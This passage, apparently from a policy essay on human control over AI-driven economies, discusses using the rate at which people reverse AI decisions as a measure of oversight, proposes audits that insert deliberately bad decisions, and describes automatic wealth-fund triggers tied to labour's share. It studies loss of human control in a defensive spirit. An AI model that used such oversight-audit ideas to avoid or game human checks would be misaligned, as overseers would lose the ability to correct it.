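The last indicator in the table, the number of AI decisions that people reverse, is the most direct measure of influence. A country where AI makes many decisions but people regularly overturn the bad ones still has meaningful control, and may be in less trouble than one where AI makes fewer decisions but nobody can reverse them. A low number of reversals is hard to interpret because the AI may be deciding well or people may have given up checking. Auditors could tell the difference by inserting a few deliberately bad decisions and seeing whether anyone stops them.

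Governments could also decide in advance how to respond when an indicator reaches a certain level. For example, a law could double contributions to a wealth fund once labour's share averaged less than 55% over five years. In the earlier example, this would happen in year 8, two years after the share itself fell below 55%. Using an average causes this short delay, but it would also keep a single recession from triggering the increase. Because the increase would be automatic, supporters wouldn't need to win another vote after workers had lost more of their bargaining power. A later government could repeal the law, but that would be harder if most voters already received money from the fund.
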